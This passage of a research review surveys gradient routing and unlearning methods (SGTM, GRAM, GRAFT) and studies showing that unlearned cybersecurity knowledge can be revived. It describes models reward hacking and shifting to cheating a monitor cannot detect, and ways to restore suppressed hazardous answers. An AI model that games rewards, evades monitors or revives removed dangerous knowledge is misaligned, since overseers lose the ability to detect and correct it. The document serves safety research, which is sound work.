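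The inference is strongest for small α, where d is also small. The Gemma student was an exact copy of its teacher at three-quarters scale. For large α, the attacks that Lee and colleagues ran after distillation are better evidence than the calculation. The most heavily damaged students were about as hard to retrain as the filtered model, whatever they had inherited. Someone could test for transfer directly by distilling the oracle into the same damaged copy. If that student relearned more slowly than the UNDO student, something must have transferred from the suppressed teacher.

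Researchers still disagree about the cause of subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers often train instead of the whole model. But Tang and colleagues also produced it by training all of a model's weights, as UNDO does.

### Can any method applied after training work?

In the 2024 discussion of *Gradient routing: masking gradients to localize computation*, which preceded the distillation experiments, Cloud suspected that methods applied after training couldn't robustly remove a strongly reinforced capability, at least without harming the model's general performance, because it would be "too deeply ingrained". Cloud added that the smallest change that makes a model fail at a task may be quite different from the smallest change that stops it relearning the task. The commenter who had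 asked for comparisons with more methods thought RMU was easier to reverse than some of them, such as TAR.

Oracle matching is strong evidence for Cloud's second point. It gave finetuning a perfect target and plenty of training, and the model still relearned the capability quickly. But UNDO also starts from a finished model, and in the small settings it was as robust as data filtering. A developer can therefore remove a capability after training by destroying enough of the network and spending the compute to rebuild it. It remains doubtful whether methods that use little compute can do the same. The commenter's request remained largely unmet, because the 2025 experiments compared UNDO with other methods applied after training and didn't test gradient routing against them.

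Lee took the more pessimistic view in the essay that no efficient method will ever work, because many behaviours share the same weights and removing one means rebuilding much of what the others depend on. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from oracle matching, which tested only training on outputs. Roger and others proposed adding noise only to the weights that matter most for the unwanted capability. Lee and colleagues agreed that this was promising, and expected it to work better for single facts, which researchers have often traced to particular parts of a network, than for a broad skill such as deception.

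More recently, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), some of the models scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing on the usual multiple-choice test. The researchers then removed the letters A to D and compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the full text of the answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the model had got right before unlearning.

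The report describes two ways the methods suppressed the models' answers. In some models, text about cybersecurity disturbed the network's internal activity. For K-FADE and CUT, two methods that worked this way, removing a single direction from that activity raised the share of questions with the correct answer in first place from 32–47 percent to 72–84 percent. This is close to Roger's guess that RMU adds a large vector when a text looks harmful and otherwise leaves the model unchanged. In other models, the answer seemed to form in the middle layers and disappear near the output. TAR, which the commenter in 2024 had expected to be harder to reverse, was one such method. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought some of the suppressed answers back to first place.

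Picking the right answer out of four is easier than using the knowledge, so these figures don't measure how much the models could help an attacker. But they avoid a weakness of relearning attacks, which may teach a model something new because they train it on the material it is supposed to have forgotten. Aghyad Deeb and Roger had dealt with this problem differently in 2024. According to 新智元, they finetuned models on some of the deleted facts and tested them on others that couldn't be inferred from the first group. Accuracy returned to 88 percent of its original level, so most of the untaught facts must still have been in the weights.

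## Later methods: incomplete labels, switchable knowledge and reward hacking

Cloud and several collaborators kept working on gradient routing after the 2024 paper. The method in that paper worked well with missing labels but made the rest of the model much worse. Selective gradient masking reduces that damage, and GRAM allows several fields of knowledge to be switched on or off. GRAFT, the only one of the three that was a MATS project, applies routing to reward hacking.

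### Masking parameters instead of activations

Igor Shilov developed selective gradient masking (SGTM) in the Anthropic Fellows Program. Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler were among the co-authors of the December 2025 paper.

The original method masked the gradient at a neuron's output, or activation, but not the gradients of its outgoing weights. If a neuron outputs h and has an outgoing weight v, it adds v·h to some value y in the next layer, and the gradient for v is

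∂L/∂v = (∂L/∂y) · h

The masked quantity, ∂L/∂h, doesn't appear in this formula, so forget data still updates v. Suppose a neuron that should learn nothing from forget data has h = 1 and v = 1. If ∂L/∂y is −2 and the learning rate is 0.1, a single forget example raises v to 1.2, and the change remains after the developer deletes the forget neurons. The original version also left some layers unmasked, so forget data could train them freely.

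An activation mask also blocks the gradient from reaching earlier layers. Forget neurons in those layers affect the loss partly through retain neurons in later layers, so the mask distorts the forget neurons' gradients too.

For labelled forget examples, SGTM computes every gradient as usual, then sets those of the retain parameters to zero before the update. The retain parameters therefore don't change, and the forget parameters get the correct gradients. For a sample of the text confidently labelled harmless, SGTM switches off the forget parameters during prediction, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. All other text, including forget text that the labels missed, trains the whole network normally.

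Shilov and colleagues used this to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. In each layer they set aside 64 of 4,096 neurons and one of 32 attention heads (the units that carry information between positions in the text). Their labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, which gave each article only one topic, so a good deal of biology in articles about medicine or chemistry presumably went unlabeled. These errors are more realistic than the random ones in the earlier story experiment.

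They compared SGTM with RMU and two data filters. The weak filter left out only biology articles, and the strict one also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then finetuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all the data.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn | Compute penalty, general subjects | Compute penalty, related subjects |
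|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | – | – |
| Weak filter | 85 million | −10% | 7% |
| Strict filter | 92 million | −15% | 67% |
| SGTM | 92 million | 5–6% | 38% |

The compute penalty is how much less compute an ordinary model would need to do equally well. The filtered models have negative penalties on general subjects because the training steps freed by filtering were used on those subjects.

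The SGTM model might resist relearning partly because it is a slightly worse model. To check, Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models from earlier in training, when their performance on general subjects matched SGTM's. In this comparison, SGTM took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model. Its biology loss also fell faster at first, so some of the knowledge was probably only suppressed.

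They measured how much unlabelled forget data gets into the retain parameters with models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the language to forget. They defined leakage as

(Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same Spanish loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in SGTM's training)

In one run, a model trained with SGTM on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens learned only as much from them as an ordinary model would from 965,000. The ratio of these two numbers, called leakage, was about 0.007. For filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because a model trained on filtered data learns normally from every token the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, and the largest model's leakage was at most 0.02 with up to 40 percent of the Spanish unlabelled. The trend is encouraging, but even the largest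 model is tiny by current standards, and these labels were missing at random.

A developer might also want to keep the model from before the deletion and offer it to vetted biologists. SGTM's default settings are bad for this, because the Wikipedia model had a compute penalty of 85 percent on biology even with its forget parameters in place. Looser masking reduced the penalty to 30 percent, but deletion then removed somewhat less of the biology than filtering did.

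### Switching knowledge on and off

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method designed to give different users different versions of one model. AE Studio, a technology company, worked with Anthropic on the method, and Cloud and Team Shard's Addie Foote are among the paper's co-authors.

GRAM adds a small module of extra neurons to every layer for each field of dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses). When the model trains on virology, the core network and the virology module make the prediction together. Training always updates the module, but it updates the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). On general text, training always updates the core, and a randomly chosen module is occasionally active too, so that the core works well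 with or without a module. After training, the developer can switch each module on or off.

Roland and colleagues report a model's performance as the compute an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss, divided by the compute for that ordinary model's full training run. A ratio of 0.5 means the model performs as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. In a first test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics whose modules were on, compared with 0.96 for separately filtered models. On stories about deadlines, one of the topics they removed, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering scored 0.65.

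For the main experiment, they trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens for each of four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialised codebase. They compared five versions of the model, one with every module off and four with a single module on. Filtering needed five training runs to produce these versions and GRAM needed one. GRAM matched filtering on general text and on the retained and removed fields. It also resisted finetuning on roughly half a million tokens from a removed field about as well as filtering did. The same attack mostly reversed an unlearning method applied after training.

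A simpler method did as well as GRAM. The team trained a model on filtered data, froze it, and trained a separate low-rank adapter (LoRA) for each field. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices to it, so there are few new numbers to learn. This method used no more training compute than GRAM. LoRA benefited from the small amount of specialised data and may lack the capacity for longer training, but the main experiment gives no reason to prefer gradient routing.

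GRAM did better in two other tests. Four modules can be switched on and off in 16 combinations, and a developer may want several on at once. With all four GRAM modules on, the model was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, although it had never trained with more than one module active. Adding the four LoRA adapters together made performance worse in every field.

The other test removed the labels from half the training data. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled text as general text, and their compute ratio on the removed fields was 0.85. GRAM kept every module active on unlabelled text and let the whole network learn from it. Its ratio was 0.60, which fits with absorption. This is the best evidence for choosing GRAM over LoRA, though Roland and colleagues still want to know what happens when labelling errors depend on the text's content.

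They also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size, and the gap between retained and removed knowledge widened as the models grew. Roland and colleagues point out that the bigger models are still better at the removed fields in absolute terms, and fall behind only in comparison with an ordinary model of the same size. Resistance to finetuning also appeared to increase with size, but the attack used the same amount of data each time, so it became weaker relative to the training. The two largest sizes had only one run each, and GRAM's result on retained virology at 5 billion parameters didn't fit the rest of the results.

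All these results measure how well a model predicts the next token. Nobody has shown that they carry over to practical tasks, or that the separation survives the training that turns a language model into an assistant. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, no Claude model uses GRAM, and the company isn't sure that its production models ever will.

A capable model might also work out the missing knowledge from documents that a user supplies. In a note added to their LessWrong post, Roland and colleagues reply that a company can monitor what users put into its model, and that removal at least makes an attacker supply a great deal of text. This answer is reasonable for a model that runs on the company's own servers, but weaker for one with public weights, where nobody is monitoring.

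### Reward hacking with an imperfect monitor

Developers can label texts about virology before training starts, but reward hacking appears in the model's own attempts during reinforcement learning, so it has to be detected as it happens. Developers use monitors for this, such as keyword detectors or other language models, which make systematic mistakes. In October 2026, Ward and colleagues introduced GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), which uses such a monitor without making it part of the reward. Turner and Cloud advised the project.

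If developers simply take away reward whenever the monitor flags an attempt, training can push the model towards cheating that the monitor misses. For example, an honest attempt might earn 1 point when it succeeds, which happens 40 percent of the time, while two kinds of cheating earn 1 point every time. If the monitor recognises only the first kind, a 2-point penalty reduces its reward to −1, but the second kind still earns 1, compared with an average of 0.4 for honest work. Training then favours the second kind, and the developer stops seeing flags even though the model still cheats.

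GRAFT leaves the rewards as they are. Both kinds of cheating still earn 1 point, so a model that has learned the detectable kind gains nothing by switching to the other. The monitor affects only where the learning happens:

1. The developer freezes a pretrained model and adds two small sets of neurons to each layer, a retain adapter and a forget adapter.
2. The model attempts tasks with both adapters on. An unflagged attempt updates both. A flagged attempt updates only the forget adapter, with its gradient doubled.
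3. In between, the model trains with only the retain adapter on, in an "anchor" environment where it can't cheat.
4. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

The doubling makes up for the blocked update to the retain adapter. Without the doubling, training would reinforce flagged cheating less than unflagged cheating, and the monitor would again influence which kind the model learned.

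GRAFT also changes how training judges an attempt. In the standard algorithm, GRPO, the model makes several attempts at one problem, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Say two flagged attempts and an honest success earn 1 point each, and an honest failure earns 0. The average is 0.75, so the success counts as +0.25 and the failure as −0.75. The retain adapter, which learns only from these two, would get more discouragement than encouragement. GRAFT averages only the unflagged attempts. The average becomes 0.5, and the two count as +0.5 and −0.5. (GRPO then divides these numbers by the spread of the rewards.)

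In the largest reinforcement learning experiment, Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, solved arithmetic puzzles by completing a short program. It could cheat in several ways, and the monitor recognised only one of them. With a reward penalty, the model stopped cheating in that way but cheated in another on about 26 percent of attempts. With GRAFT, it cheated on up to 38 percent of attempts before the deletion and 1.6 percent afterwards, compared with 4.7 percent at the start of training. Its success rate on puzzles where cheating was impossible rose by 16 to 19 percentage points, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. A version with the same two adapters but no routing still cheated on about 22 percent of attempts.

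The model settled early on cheating that the monitor could detect and never took up the other kinds. That left little undetected cheating to remove, so this experiment doesn't show that GRAFT can remove it. Six toy environments with a 135-million-parameter model are a better test, because in some of them the model kept cheating in both detectable and undetectable ways throughout training. GRAFT reduced cheating more than any other method there, though it often did worse on the intended task than a penalty did. The result also depended on which kinds of cheating the monitor could detect. When the team swapped the detectable and undetectable kinds in one environment, the final model cheated about 60 percent of the time.

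Absorption could explain why deleting the forget adapter removes undetected cheating, but the evidence for this is weak. In exploratory toy experiments, the gradients didn't separate between the adapters as clearly as Shilov and colleagues had found with Spanish. Alternatively, the forget adapter may already make undetected cheating likely, so another example of it produces only a small update to the retain adapter.

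The team also tried LoRA adapters, which separated the behaviours less well. Two LoRA adapters add to the same matrix, giving W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ could take any values, both would get the same gradient on every unflagged attempt and learn the same things. Low-rank adapters probably have a milder form of this problem. GRAM's LoRA comparison avoided it because each adapter trained separately on its own field.

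The last experiment used distillation. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on records of stronger models doing coding tasks, half of which contained reward hacking, and labelled only a fifth of the hacks. They then gave the trained model 99 new tasks and explicitly told it to cheat. The model never cheated, while both the untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered records cheated on roughly 30 percent of the tasks. It also solved as many tasks honestly as the perfectly filtered model. Without the instruction, nearly every method kept cheating below about 5 percent, so the experiment provides little evidence about which is best in ordinary use. Each method had only one training run, and zero cases in 99 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent.

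Ward and colleagues also chose reinforcement learning environments where penalties were known to fail, and don't estimate how common such cases are. None of the monitors in those experiments was a language model, although developers might well use one in practice. GRAFT can't help if the model always cheats, because the retain adapter then has no honest successes to learn from.

### Do these methods cost too much?

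A LessWrong reviewer of the 2024 work thought it belonged among that year's ten best posts, but was unsure whether methods like gradient routing could ever cost less than ten times as much as ordinary training. Results from the original version gave good reason for this doubt. When Shilov and colleagues used it to train a model on Wikipedia, the model ended up about where the weakly filtered model had been after 20 percent of its training, so it needed roughly five times the compute to get there.

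SGTM's penalty of 5 or 6 percent on general subjects is far below that. GRAM used the same training compute as an ordinary model and had at most 10 percent more active parameters in the layers it extended. It scored 0.94 on general stories, compared with 0.96 for filtering. GRAFT's two adapters together made the models 0.4 to 1.2 percent larger. In the 8-billion-parameter experiment, the anchor environment added 64 attempts to every 1,024.

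So a tenfold compute penalty is clearly avoidable at this scale. But the penalty is larger for subjects close to the removed one. SGTM's 38 percent penalty on medicine, chemistry and the environment would matter a lot to a company that wanted a good medical assistant with no knowledge of virology. Beyond compute, Roland and colleagues expect that building GRAM into a production system would take significant effort and add complexity that leading developers may prefer to avoid. Routing is worthwhile mainly when labels are poor or when one model has to serve several groups of users.

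### Other researchers' versions

An independent researcher tried to do without labelled attempts by using a steering vector, computed from about 20 pairs of honest and cheating solutions, to decide which attempts to route. The vectors were too imprecise for this. The researcher then used the same kind of contrast to set the starting weights of two adapters, so that one would be more likely to learn cheating. Deleting that adapter reduced cheating from 53 to 20 percent. But the test had only 32 prompts, and a control with the direction reversed ended at 22 percent, so it isn't clear how much the steering vector contributed.

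In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), Jin, Ma and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory adapted gradient routing to already pretrained models. They worked with mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small expert networks and a router that picks a few of them for each token. They added eight new experts to each layer and trained the model so that hazardous text used and updated the new experts, while general text used and updated the old ones. They then deleted the new experts and applied a light round of RMU. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 83.2 to 32.4 percent, where guessing would give 25, and the MMLU score fell from 82.4 to 77.2.

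The removal seemed to last when Jin and colleagues put the new experts back for finetuning and deleted them again afterwards. After 250 million tokens of ordinary finetuning, accuracy was 42.8 percent, compared with 78.3 percent for a model treated with RMU alone. But the public model doesn't include those experts. When the team finetuned the model without them, accuracy rose to 63 percent, even though they had removed the life-science material from the training data. A deliberate attack would probably recover more.
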